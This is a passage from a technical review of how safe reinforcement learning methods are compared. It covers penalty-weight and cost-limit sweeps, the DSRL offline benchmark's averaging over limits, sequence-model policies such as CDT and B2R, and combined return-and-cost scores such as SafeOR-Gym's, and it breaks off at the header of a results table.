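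The gradient rule got most of its wins by staying within the limit. It had the highest return of the three methods in only one of its seven wins (Hopper at 25), and in three others it was the only feasible method. On Goal at a limit of 25, no method was feasible. The fixed weight and the gradient rule exceeded the limit by about half a unit, with costs of 25.48 and 25.52, and the PID rule had a cost of 30.84. With a limit of 26, the fixed weight would have won.

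On Circle at a limit of 25, the PID rule beats the fixed weight by 0.94 in return, but its cost is almost five times as high. Many people would prefer the policy trained with the fixed weight.

On Hopper, loosening the limit from 25 to 400 raised the gradient rule's cost from 24.5 to 358 but left its return at 1,683. On Ant, the same change raised its cost from 28 to 323 and lowered its return from 3,387 to 2,727. A looser limit cannot lower an ideal learner's return, so these results reflect training failures rather than the tasks' real trade-offs.

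Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that testing only one PID setting weakens their comparison of the two automatic rules. They set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, which switches off the response to rising cost. By the formulas, one unit of excess cost adds 0.035 to the weight at each update under the gradient rule, but only 0.0001 to the PID rule's running total. On Goal at a limit of 10, the matching fixed weight was 4.67 and the automatic rules started at 1. With an excess of 20 units, the PID rule would need more than 1,800 updates to close that gap, or about all of training if the weight updates once per batch of 20,000 steps. That may be why the PID rule finished with a cost of 27.47 on this task, and a faster setting might have changed the winners.

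The fixed weights have problems too. Spoor and colleagues chose them from smoothed curves, and on Circle the weight meant to give a cost of 25 gave 4.75. Results also varied a lot between seeds. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed weight performed best with an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation was 428, so some of the ten runs must have been well over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, since Lagrangian methods don't guarantee that any single run will comply.

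Nearly all of the evidence comes from PPO. A small trial on Circle used SAC, a different learning algorithm, with 15 penalty weights and five seeds. The resulting curve had a different shape from PPO's and showed a worse trade-off. The curves therefore depend on both the task and the learning algorithm.

Spoor and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish such curves and that researchers test at several limits, including at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. Their suggested limits, none of which is the customary 25, are 20 and 150 for Circle; 15 and 40 for Goal; 50 and 150 for Button; 10 and 50 for Push; 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper; and 5 and 400 for the other three tasks.

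### Sweeps in a video game and a therapy chatbot

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, ran a smaller sweep on six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which agents see the world through first-person images. They trained PPOCost with four penalty weights on the easiest level of each task. The final costs were:

| Task | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
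| Armament Burden | 9.09 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture | 92.23 | 19.13 | 6.00 | 2.12 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.49 | 23.06 | 6.03 | 0.03 |
| Collateral Damage | 41.34 | 33.23 | 24.60 | 8.55 |
| Precipice Plunge | 408.35 | 399.14 | 2.29 | 1.20 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 13.25 | 10.28 | 6.37 | 0.20 |

Cost falls on every task as the weight rises, but by very different amounts. Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 reduces cost by about two-thirds on Collateral Damage and almost eliminates it on Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. A weight that works at one difficulty level may also not work at another. In the main experiments, a weight of 1 gave a return of 28.21 on the first level of Remedy Rush. On the second level, the return was 0.01 and the cost 0.03, so the agent had learned to collect almost nothing.

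In Precipice Plunge, the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave, either by leaping straight down or by following a winding staircase. Its cost is the damage it takes from falling. When the penalty weight rises from 0.5 to 1, the cost drops from 399 to 2.3, with no intermediate values.

At a weight of 0.5, the agent failed to find the careful descent, which scores far better than leaping on the training objective. Plain PPO earned 243 on this task by leaping, and in the main experiments PPOCost earned 238 at a cost of only 0.69. At this weight, a cost of 399 subtracts 200 from the return, so leaping scores about 44 and the careful descent about 237. A sweep shows the policy a learner found at each weight, which may be far from the best one available.

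Results from people and from newer methods support this. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons back to a base, a human player earned a reward of 18.60 at a cost of 42.83, while PPOPID earned 8.99 at a cost of 49.79. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues reported results with higher average reward and lower average cost than the human player's in several HASARD settings.

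Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, used a penalty weight to train a language model as a therapy chatbot. The model, Qwen3-4B, talked to simulated patients, and a second language model judged each conversation. The judge scored nine therapy skills, which Huang and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and flagged four kinds of safety violation: giving medical advice, and failing to respond to a crisis, to abuse or to a patient's trouble with daily functioning. The reward was

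R = (sum of the nine skill scores) − λ × (number of violations).

They tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The two largest often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training, so they settled on 0.1. These are the judge's average scores:

| Model | Skill | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained with weight 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained with weight 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

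Training for skill alone slightly raised the violation rate. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.13 and the skill score was also higher, so the penalised model dominates the unpenalised one. These two points show no trade-off between safety and performance, but two usable weights are too few to trace a frontier, and a trade-off may appear at violation rates below 0.13.

The absolute numbers need some caution because the judge that produced them also supplied the training reward. Human clinicians who rated the penalised model's conversations put its violation rate at 0.20, down from 0.38 before training. The weight is also low as a value judgement. Ignoring a patient in crisis lowers the model's reward by 0.1, the same amount as losing 0.6 of a point on one of nine skills that the judge marks out of six. The weight worked because the model could avoid many violations without giving up skill,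 and it is a poor measure of how bad a violation is.

### Points that no weight finds

Even a perfect learner with unlimited weights to try can miss part of the frontier. The invented example with methods A and B had five undominated operating points: (5, 10), (10, 12), (15, 16), (25, 21) and (60, 26). Scoring each as return minus λ times cost gives these winners:

| Penalty weight | Best point |
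|---|---|
| below 0.14 | (60, 26) |
| 0.14 to 0.5 | (25, 21) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | (15, 16) |
| above 0.6 | (5, 10) |

No weight makes B's cautious point, (10, 12), the best. It scores higher than (5, 10) only at weights below 0.4, since it has 2 more return and 5 more cost. It scores higher than (15, 16) only at weights above 0.8, since it has 4 less return and 5 less cost. A frontier point that is best under some weight is a *supported point*, so (10, 12) is *unsupported*. The result is the same whether the weight is used to train policies or to rank finished ones.

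The reason is that the frontier has a dent at (10, 12), directly below the point (10, 13) on the straight line from (5, 10) to (15, 16). Someone could reach (10, 13) by flipping a coin before each episode to choose between the two policies at the ends of that line. The average cost would be (5 + 15)/2 = 10 and the average return (10 + 16)/2 = 13.

A sweep can also miss a point because its weights are too far apart. The point (15, 16) is supported, but only by weights between 0.5 and 0.6, so a sweep of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would skip it.

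### When randomised policies close the dents

Paternain and colleagues proved that dents like this disappear if the agent may use any randomised policy. Their theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

The proof describes each policy by the share of its time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares. Averaging the shares of two policies always gives shares that some single policy produces, so for any two policies there is another whose return and cost are exactly halfway between theirs. That policy can randomise its actions along the way, so it doesn't need to pick one of the two policies at random at the start. The same holds for any other mixture, so the curve of best achievable return against the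 cost limit never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

It follows that the *duality gap* is zero. This gap is the difference between the answer when the weight is chosen last, as in the max-min problem above, and the answer when it is chosen first, as in Lagrangian algorithms. Paternain and colleagues conclude that sweeping the weights traces the same frontier as sweeping the cost limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers from the theorem that constrained learning is in principle no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right weight.

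Finding the right weight may not be enough. In the example, a weight of 0.6 gives (5, 10), (15, 16) and every mixture of the two the same score of 7, so training with that weight could end at any of them. A slightly lower weight leads to (15, 16) and a slightly higher one to (5, 10). Under a limit of 10, a rule that adjusts the weight automatically could therefore keep switching between a policy that exceeds the limit and one that is more cautious than necessary.

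The theorem also covers more policies than neural networks usually represent. Paternain and colleagues extend it to networks that can approximate any policy to within an error ε, and show that the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. They tested this on a small grid where an agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter unsafe one. With exact optimisation, the gap effectively vanished. It grew when they made the agent treat neighbouring squares as the same place, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task.

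They admit that the theorem doesn't cover most networks in common use, because these output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single distribution over actions. A robot controlled by such a network can't easily choose between steering sharply left and sharply right around a hazard, because averaging the two would send it straight into the hazard.

This casts doubt on part of the Hopper curve. If the theorem applied and training were perfect, a frontier could only get flatter as cost rises, but Hopper's gets steep again above a cost of about 300. Those points can't all be the best policies for their weights. The cause could be incomplete training, the changing scale of the cost signal, smoothing or the limits of the network. If the curve is accurate for the trained policies, mixing a policy from its left end with one from its right end would give a higher average return than the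 policies in the middle. The limit of 200 that Spoor and colleagues suggest is in that middle stretch, which may be flat only because of how they trained the agents.

### Why a coin flip may not be acceptable

A mixture meets the cost limit only on average. With a limit of 10, the coin flip between (5, 10) and (15, 16) is feasible, but half of the episodes use a policy whose cost is 50 percent over the limit. Mixing (5, 10) with the highest-cost point, (60, 26), is also feasible if the high-cost policy runs in one episode out of 11, but its average cost in those episodes is six times the limit.

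This is harmless if cost adds up over time, as with wear on a robot's joints, since only the total matters. It is much harder to defend if each episode is a separate trip with different passengers. An operator who flips the coin knows in advance that some passengers will travel under a policy that breaks the limit, and other passengers' safer trips do not reduce their risk.

Someone who wants every trip to run under a policy that meets the limit would choose B, at (10, 12), over the mixture and accept one unit less return. If the other four policies were available, no penalty weight in a sweep would select B. But (10, 12) is also an average, and B's cost could vary from trip to trip as much as the mixture's does.

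## Comparing methods across several cost limits

A cost limit can select B's cautious point, (10, 12), even though no penalty weight does. Of the five undominated policies, that point has the highest return at a cost of 10 or less. Researchers can therefore explore the trade-off with a limit sweep, which varies the limit instead of the weight. Limits are also easier to share between methods than weights, because a limit of 10 sets the same requirement for every method, while a penalty weight of 0.5 can lead to quite different costs in two methods.

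A limit sweep has four steps:

1. Choose a list of limits before seeing any results.
2. Train each method once for each limit or, if the method allows it, train one policy and give it each limit as an input.
3. Measure the cost and return that each policy achieves.
4. Compare the achieved cost with the requested limit, then compare returns among the methods that met it.

Suppose methods A and B from the invented example each deliver their best feasible policy at every limit. The results at four limits are:

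| Cost limit | Return of A | Return of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | none feasible | A |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | B |
| 20 | 16 | 12 | A |
| 25 | 16 | 21 | B |

A researcher who tested only at a limit of 20 would report that A is better, while one who tested only at the customary 25 would report that B is better. The choice of limit therefore determines which method appears better. Rankings of real methods also change with the limit. When Spoor and colleagues compared methods at two limits per task, only one task in eight had the same winner at both.

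### The DSRL benchmark

Limit sweeps are standard in offline safe learning, where the agent learns only from recorded episodes. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual benchmark, DSRL, which is built from more than 75,000 recorded episodes. It covers 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym (similar tasks with shorter episodes) and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

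To make the recordings, Liu and colleagues trained several safe learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They then pooled the episodes and removed some of those with nearly the same cost and return. Each dataset therefore contains cautious, moderate and reckless behaviour, which gives a method examples to learn from at a range of limits.

Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested agents at a single cost limit. They test every method at three limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. They compare using several limits to the area under the curve, which summarises how a classifier performs over all possible decision thresholds.

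They put the results on common scales as follows:

normalised return = (J_r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = (J_c + ε) / (d + ε)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. The published formula also multiplies the return by 100, but the results tables leave this out. If the recorded returns run from 10 to 50, a return of 40 scores 0.75. A cost of 15 under a limit of 20 also scores 0.75.

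The highest recorded return is scored as 1 regardless of its cost, so a policy that obeys a strict cost limit may be unable to reach 1. A normalized return of 0.5 could therefore be poor on one task and close to the best possible within the limit on another.

Each entry in the results tables is an average over the three limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes. A method counts as safe on a task if its average normalised cost is below 1, and the winner is the safe method with the highest average return.

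### How averaging hides a broken limit

A method can fail one limit and still count as safe, because the pass-or-fail test comes after the averaging. Suppose a policy has a cost of 15 whatever the limit. At limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the limit of 10 by 50%.

Such a policy can even rank first. Method A's middle setting has a cost of 15 and a return of 16. The table below compares A and B, each using its best feasible policy at each limit, with a third method that uses A's middle setting at every limit. Entries in the first three rows are (cost, return).

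| | A | B | A's middle setting throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 10 | (5, 10) | (10, 12) | (15, 16) |
| Limit 20 | (15, 16) | (10, 12) | (15, 16) |
| Limit 40 | (30, 20) | (25, 21) | (15, 16) |
| Average normalised cost | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Average return | 15.3 | 15.0 | 16.0 |

The third method has the highest average return because it exceeded the strictest limit. At a limit of 10, it earned a return of 16, while the two methods that stayed within the limit earned 10 and 12. The average includes the extra return it gained by exceeding the limit.

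Even when returns are averaged over several limits, whoever chooses the limits can affect which method comes first. Moving the middle limit by five units, so that the limits are 10, 25 and 40, leaves A's average return at 15.3 but raises B's to 18.0, which moves B into first place.

If a policy has the same cost C at every limit, its average normalised cost is C × (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40)/3, or C divided by about 17.1. Averaging over the three limits therefore gives any method that ignores them the same normalised cost as a single limit of about 17.1 would. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the equivalent single limit is 34.3.

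The DSRL results include a method of this kind, BC-All, which copies the recorded behaviour, safe or not, and never receives a limit. On the first Point Goal level, Liu and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.95 for it, so it counts as safe. Because BC-All never sees the limit, its cost should be about the same in all three tests. That would put it at about 33, well over the strictest limit of 20.

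BC-All counts as safe on seven of the 38 tasks. By the same arithmetic, its cost exceeded the strictest limit on four of those seven, at about 33, 31, 31 and 21. This calculation doesn't work for methods that respond to the limit. BCQ-Lag, an offline method with a Lagrangian penalty, ranks first on the same Point Goal task with a normalised cost of 0.98, but a reader can't tell from that average which of the three limits it met.

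The simplest remedy is to apply the test at each limit and report all three results. If researchers need a single number, they can average only the excess over each limit, much as the violation score in the Safety Gym protocol does. The policy whose cost is always 15 would then have excesses of 0.5, 0 and 0, and staying under the looser limits would not offset the first excess.

### Same data, different limits

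Papers that use the DSRL recordings don't all use the same cost limits. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the B2R method, keeps Liu and colleagues' limits for its main results. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduces the FOCAL method, describes its procedure as the standard DSRL protocol but uses one stricter limit per suite.

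| Results | Limits for Safety-Gymnasium | Limits for the other suites | Basis of the safety verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL (2023) | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | average over three limits |
| B2R, main results (2025) | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | average over three limits |
| FOCAL | 10 | 5 | one limit |

The choice of cost limits can by itself change whether a method counts as safe. On the first Car Goal level, copying all the recorded behaviour has a normalised cost of 0.33 in the DSRL results, which counts as safe, and 1.54 in the FOCAL results, which counts as unsafe. Before normalisation, the costs are about 11 and 15. Both are within all three DSRL limits but above a limit of 10.

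That conversion works only because the copying method ignores the limit. BCQ-Lag uses the limit to set its penalty during training, so a different limit produces a different policy, and readers can't calculate its cost under one limit from its cost under another. It ranks first on the Car Goal task in the DSRL results, with a normalised cost of 0.78. In the FOCAL results its normalised cost is 2.76, or nearly 28 units against a limit of 10.

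The suite averages also cover different sets of tasks. DSRL's full average for Safety-Gymnasium covers 21 tasks, while FOCAL's covers nine and leaves out every task with the Point robot. FOCAL's record of meeting the limit on every task therefore covers only 26 of the 38 tasks. Judging each task at a single limit avoids the averaging problem, but it can't show whether the ranking would hold at another limit.

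Reruns can differ a great deal even with the same limits. Su and colleagues' main table has the same result as Liu and colleagues' for the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on a driving task called mediummean: a normalised return of 0.45 and a normalised cost of 0.75. When Su and colleagues ran CDT on that task themselves in a separate experiment, its return was 0.81 and its cost was 1.92. The first result is within the cost limit and the second is far over it, although the protocol was the same. Anyone comparing a new method with CDT on this task ought to rerun CDT rather than pick whichever result suits them.

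Su and colleagues also compared B2R with FISOR, a method that tries to keep the agent out of unsafe states altogether, under stricter limits than those in DSRL. These limits came from FISOR's original evaluation and are also used in the FOCAL results. On six tasks, both methods met the limit and B2R had the higher return. On the three driving tasks, B2R dominated FISOR, with a higher return and no more cost.

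The comparison is less clear on the other three tasks. FISOR incurred zero cost on all of them, while B2R used 98 percent of the cost limit on Ball Circle and 99 percent on Ant Velocity. B2R earned more reward on both, with 0.60 against FISOR's 0.34 on Ball Circle and 0.97 against 0.89 on Ant Velocity. At a limit of zero, FISOR would win on both tasks unless B2R could be retrained to incur no cost.

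### When one limit does not suit every task

A uniform cost limit makes results easier to compare across tasks, but it can make methods hard to tell apart. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* calls uniform limits "often uninformative", because a loose limit has no effect on an easy task and a tight one can make a hard task infeasible. Its main experiments use limits of 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button.

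At a uniform cost limit of 20, every method's return fell to near zero on two tasks, Push and Button. The methods differed clearly at the looser limits. On Button, the paper's own method, PbCRL, had a return of 8.73 at a cost of 37.5, while RLSF had a return of −2.01 at a cost of 4.3.

If every method earns almost nothing on Button at a cost limit of 20, that is a good reason to add looser limits to the sweep, but not to drop the tight one. The result at 20 would mean that none of the methods can yet do the task with so few unsafe steps. Someone who needs that level of safety would want to know this more than which method does best at 40. Reporting both limits would show the shared failure and still let readers compare the methods.

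### Policies that take the limit as an input

When every limit needs its own training run, testing a method at three limits with three seeds on 38 tasks takes 342 runs. A method that trains one policy to accept the limit as an input needs only 114, and the user can change the limit after training. In 2023, Liu and colleagues wrote that only methods based on sequence models could do this effectively.

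CDT is the best-known example. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next action from a recent stretch of the episode and two counters, one for the remaining return and one for the remaining cost. During training, the counters hold the actual return and cost from the rest of the recorded episode, so the network learns which actions tend to precede a given amount of each.

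To use the trained policy, the user sets the counters to a desired return and a cost limit, and the program subtracts each step's reward and cost from them. With a limit of 20, the cost counter is at 15 after five units of cost. Nothing in this procedure enforces the limit. The network imitates recorded episodes that had about 15 units of cost still to come, and it has little relevant data if there were few such episodes or if the desired return is too high for the limit.

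Su and colleagues argue that CDT makes a basic mistake by treating the two counters alike. The desired return is a target, but the cost limit is a ceiling, so an episode that stays far below it is acceptable. CDT learns what to do at a limit of 20 mainly from episodes that cost about 20. CDT's average normalised cost in DSRL fits this account, since it is just over the limit of 1, at 1.06 on Safety-Gymnasium and 1.04 on Bullet-Safety-Gym. This is suggestive at most, because averages over three limits could also be near 1 for other reasons.

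B2R changes the training data instead of the network's task. It discards every episode that cost more than the limit, then raises the cost counter in the remaining episodes so that each starts at the limit. Under a limit of 20, an episode that cost 6 has a counter that starts at 20 and ends at 14. The network learns that a limit of 20 allows the behaviour in any recorded episode that cost 20 or less.

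The standard version of B2R needs separate training for each limit, because the limit determines which episodes it keeps. Su and colleagues also tried a version that prepares the data for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merges the three sets and trains one agent. They compared it with three specialised agents on three tasks. Multiplying their normalised costs by the limits gives these results, written as (cost, normalised return):

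| Task | Limit | One agent for all limits | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| easysparse (driving) | 10 | (4.8, 0.70) | (2.6, 0.63) |
| easysparse (driving) | 20 | (22.4, 0.81) | (21.6, 0.80) |
| easysparse (driving) | 40 | (28.0, 0.86) | (32.4, 0.89) |
| Ball Circle | 10 | (9.0, 0.68) | (8.1, 0.65) |
| Ball Circle | 20 | (15.2, 0.71) | (15.8, 0.70) |
| Ball Circle | 40 | (15.6, 0.73) | (6.4, 0.65) |
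| Ant Velocity | 10 | (7.3, 1.00) | (4.5, 0.98) |
| Ant Velocity | 20 | (10.6, 1.00) | (9.2, 0.99) |
| Ant Velocity | 40 | (12.8, 0.99) | (13.6, 1.00) |

The single agent, trained once, does about as well as the specialised ones. Its cost rises with the requested limit on all three tasks, though on Ball Circle it barely changes between limits of 20 and 40.

On easysparse, both versions exceed the cost limit of 20. Their normalised costs averaged over the three limits are 0.77 and 0.72, so both would count as safe. B2R's headline result, that it meets the safety constraint on 35 of the 38 tasks, is based on averages like these. Since easysparse is one of the 35, B2R must meet all three limits on fewer than 35 tasks.

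Of the three specialised agents on Ball Circle, the one trained for a limit of 40 had the lowest cost, 6.4, and a lower return than the one trained for 20. It matched the return of the agent trained for 10 at a lower cost, so it would be the better choice even for someone with a limit of 10. With three training runs and 20 episodes each, this could be partly noise, but it is still a reason to plot the achieved cost against the requested limit before describing a set of policies as a trade-off curve.

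An achieved cost below the limit matters only where a higher cost would have brought more return. On Ant Velocity, return is already at the top of the scale with a limit of 10, so a policy has nothing to gain from a higher cost. When the limit is raised, the single agent's cost rises from 7.3 to 12.8 and its return falls from 1.00 to 0.99.

Su and colleagues also tested how CDT responds to stricter requests. They set its cost target to 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the true limit and measured its cost as a fraction of the true limit, averaged over three limits:

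| Task | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Car Circle | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| harddense (driving) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| mediummean (driving) | 1.85 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.92 |

On the first three tasks, CDT's cost falls roughly in line with the target given to the policy as an input. On Car Circle, for example, lowering the target by 30 percent reduces cost by about a third and normalised return only from 0.72 to 0.71. On mediummean, the fourth task, changing the target has almost no effect, and CDT's cost stays at nearly twice the limit.

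The same experiment helps explain B2R's lead over CDT. On Car Circle, B2R had a return of 0.71 and a cost of 0.68, almost the same as CDT with an 80 percent target, so B2R's lower cost there could come simply from aiming lower. But no target brought CDT close to B2R on mediummean or harddense. B2R had a return of 0.88 and a cost of 0.63 on mediummean. On harddense, its return was 0.48, while CDT's never exceeded 0.25.

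## Combining return and cost in one score

A limit sweep gives several returns and costs for each method, and readers may still not know which method to use. Some benchmarks therefore combine return and cost in a single score. Every such score contains an exchange rate, which is the amount of return that makes up for one more unit of cost. This rate is explicit in some formulas, but in others it varies between policies or depends on which other methods are compared.

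### Return minus weighted cost

The simplest version is the *weighted-Lagrangian score*:

score = J_r − w J_c

Lagrangian methods maximise return minus weighted cost during training. An evaluator can score finished policies with the same formula, using one fixed weight w for all of them, regardless of the weights used to train them.

In the invented example, methods A and B each have three settings. Taking the setting with the highest score for each method gives these results, with operating points written as (cost, return):

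| Weight w | Best of A | Best of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (30, 20), score 17 | (60, 26), score 20 | B |
| 0.5 | (15, 16), score 8.5 | (25, 21), score 8.5 | tie |
| 1 | (5, 10), score 5 | (10, 12), score 2 | A |

B scores higher when the weight on cost is below 0.5, and A scores higher when it is above 0.5. This break-even weight is more useful than any of the scores because readers can compare it with their own preferences. Someone who would give up more than half a point of return to avoid one unit of cost should choose A, and someone who would give up less should choose B.

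The break-even weight is only this clear when all the settings are known. If a paper reports A at its cautious setting and B at its reckless one, the break-even weight falls to 0.29, and A scores higher above it. If it reports A at its reckless setting and B at its cautious one, the break-even weight is 0.4, and A scores higher below it. Researchers who use a weighted score can therefore still choose the settings that suit them.

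A weighted score can also disagree with a cost limit about which method is best, whatever the weight. Of the four CRAX results on the easiest Point Goal task, PPOLag (cost 24.9, return 34.3) won because it had the highest return within the cost limit of 25. If the score is return minus a weight times cost, FOCOPS (cost 25.1, return 37.2) comes first at weights below about 0.68 and PPOCost (cost 10.2, return 27.1) comes first above that. PPOLag doesn't come first at any weight because it is an unsupported point among the four.

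Subtracting the cost limit d inside the bracket gives a score that seems to penalise only violations:

score = J_r − w (J_c − d)

As in training, the limit only adds a constant, w d, so the ranking doesn't change. With a limit of 20 and a weight of 1, every score goes up by 20. A's cautious setting, (5, 10), then scores 25 and its middle setting, (15, 16), scores 21. Both are feasible and the middle setting has six more return, but the cautious one ranks higher because lowering cost raises the score even below the limit.

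If reducing cost below the limit makes a policy no safer, a combined score should not reward the reduction. Lagrangian training largely avoids this mistake because the weight on cost falls for as long as cost stays under the limit, and can reach zero. An evaluation score with a fixed weight keeps rewarding reductions below the limit.

### Penalising only the excess

A one-sided penalty removes the credit:

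score = J_r − w max(0, J_c − d)

In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) combine return and cost in a score they call the penalized return. They argue that many real limits are soft: exceeding them is undesirable but not catastrophic. For example, a machine that uses more energy than planned is inefficient but still does its job. They also point out that people often set limits badly. A product manager may ask that a product metric not fall by more than roughly some percentage, without knowing whether that is achievable.

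Calian and colleagues test on some tasks where the agent can meet the limit and on others where it cannot. When the limit can't be met, every method fails a pass-or-fail rule, but a one-sided penalty still ranks the methods.

The same problem occurred on the Goal task in the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, where no method met the cost limit of 25. The fixed weight had a cost of 25.48 and a return of 23.80, while the PID rule had a cost of 30.84 and a return of 24.73. A one-sided penalty ranks the fixed weight first if it subtracts more than about 0.17 of return per unit of excess cost, and the PID rule first if it subtracts less. Ranking them this way seems more sensible than naming no winner, since the fixed weight missed the limit by about half a unit.

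The drawback is that enough return can now make up for breaking the limit. With a limit of 20 and a weight of 0.5, B's middle setting, (25, 21), loses 2.5 points for exceeding the limit by five and scores 18.5. A's middle setting, (15, 16), loses nothing and scores 16, so the infeasible policy ranks higher.

In this example, a weight above 1 would put the feasible policy first. But no finite weight does so in every case, because a policy can exceed the limit very slightly and earn much more return. On the CRAX task, FOCOPS was 0.1 over the limit and earned 2.9 more return than PPOLag, so the weight would have to be above 29 for PPOLag to score higher. As the weight grows, the score becomes more like the pass-or-fail rule, including its abrupt changes at the limit.

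For a soft limit such as energy use, the score is meant to let higher return make up for a small excess. If exceeding the limit could kill someone, it makes more sense to first remove the policies that exceed it, then rank the rest by return.

### Letting every weight vote

Choosing a weight is awkward, and one benchmark tries to get around it by trying many. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2026), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built nine simulated problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In one of them an agent runs power stations, in another it manages stock in a supply chain, and in a third it schedules repairs for industrial compressors. They tested eight safe learning algorithms with a cost limit of 25 and compared them in three steps:

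1. In each environment, they remove every algorithm that another one dominates.
2. They score the remaining algorithms by S_α = α R̃ − (1 − α) C̃, where R̃ and C̃ are return and cost, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They do this for 101 evenly spaced values of α, from 0 to 1.
3. They name as best-performing the algorithm that has the highest score at the most values of α.

S_α depends only on cost at α = 0 and only on return at α = 1. For α > 0, dividing S_α by α gives R̃ − ((1 − α)/α) C̃, which is the weighted-Lagrangian score with a weight of (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.5 the weight is 1, so going from the lowest to the highest return raises the score by as much as going from the lowest to the highest cost reduces it.

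Ramanujam and colleagues take this approach because they think that combining return and cost in one number can hide real trade-offs. They also plot S_α against α for the undominated algorithms in each environment, so a reader with a particular α can look up the best algorithm for it. The plots are more informative than the label "best-performing", which depends on weighting every α equally. Few people are equally likely to care only about safety, only about return, or about any mix of the two. A power grid operator, for example, would probably want to ignore most of the upper half of the range of α.

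### How a failed entrant changes the winner

The votes also depend on which algorithms are compared. Suppose A's cautious and middle settings and B's middle and reckless settings are treated as four separate algorithms. Their costs range from 5 to 60 and their returns from 10 to 26. B's middle setting, with a cost of 25 and a return of 21, therefore has a rescaled cost of 20/55, or 0.36, and a rescaled return of 11/16, or 0.69. The table shows how many of the 101 values of α each algorithm wins, first among the four and then after adding a fifth with a cost of 500 and a return of 10.

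| Entrant | Values won among four | Values won among five |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious (5, 10) | 33 | 6 |
| A middle (15, 16) | 4 | 1 |
| B middle (25, 21) | 31 | 12 |
| B reckless (60, 26) | 33 | 82 |
| Failed algorithm (500, 10) | not entered | 0 |

Among the four, the safest and the riskiest entrants tie on the grid. Over the continuous range, the riskiest is just ahead, with 32.9 percent to the safest's 32.7 percent. Both get a large share partly because they are at the ends of the range, where one of the two objectives hardly counts.

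The failed algorithm is worse than A's cautious setting on cost and no better on return, so nobody would choose it. But including it widens the cost scale from 55 units to 495. The scaled difference between costs of 5 and 60 then falls from 1 to 0.11, and the riskiest entrant's share rises to 81 percent, even though the original four policies haven't changed.

A's middle setting also loses values to a close competitor, B's middle setting. If B's had not entered, A's would have won 24 values instead of 4. An entrant's share therefore depends on how much it differs from the others as well as on how good it is.

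Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in constraint violations and so occasionally favour high-reward methods across a wider range of α.

Their description says only that they rescale "within each environment", not whether the dominated algorithms help to set the scale. The published returns and costs show that they do. The rule gives the published winners when all eight algorithms set the scale, but if only the undominated ones are used, it gives a different winner in SchedMaintEnv-v1, the compressor problem with random machine failures.

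In that environment, TRPOLag (TRPO-Lagrangian) had a cost of 21 and a return of −1,217, while SACLag had a cost of 11,521 and a return of −274. Returns are negative because they represent money spent. TRPOLag wins at 53 values of α and SACLag at 41. A third algorithm, DDPGLag, had both the highest cost and the lowest return, so it drops out at the first step. But its return of −1,701 stretches the return scale, which makes SACLag's advantage in return count for less. Without DDPGLag, SACLag would win at 50 values and TRPOLag at 46, and the benchmark would rank SACLag best even though its cost was 460 times the limit.

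Including one bad method in the comparison can therefore favour either risky or safe policies. The invented method's extremely high cost favoured the riskiest policy, while DDPGLag's extremely low return favoured a safe one.

### What the SafeOR-Gym rule selected

Over the eight environments in the main results, TRPOLag was best-performing in three, FOCOPS and SACLag in two each, and OnCRPO and SACPID in one each, with SACLag and SACPID tied in one environment. The label "best-performing" means very different things across environments. The next table compares four of these winners with the algorithm that a cost limit of 25 would have selected. The counts of α values follow from the published returns and costs.

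| Environment | Winner (cost, return) | Values of α won | Highest return within the limit |
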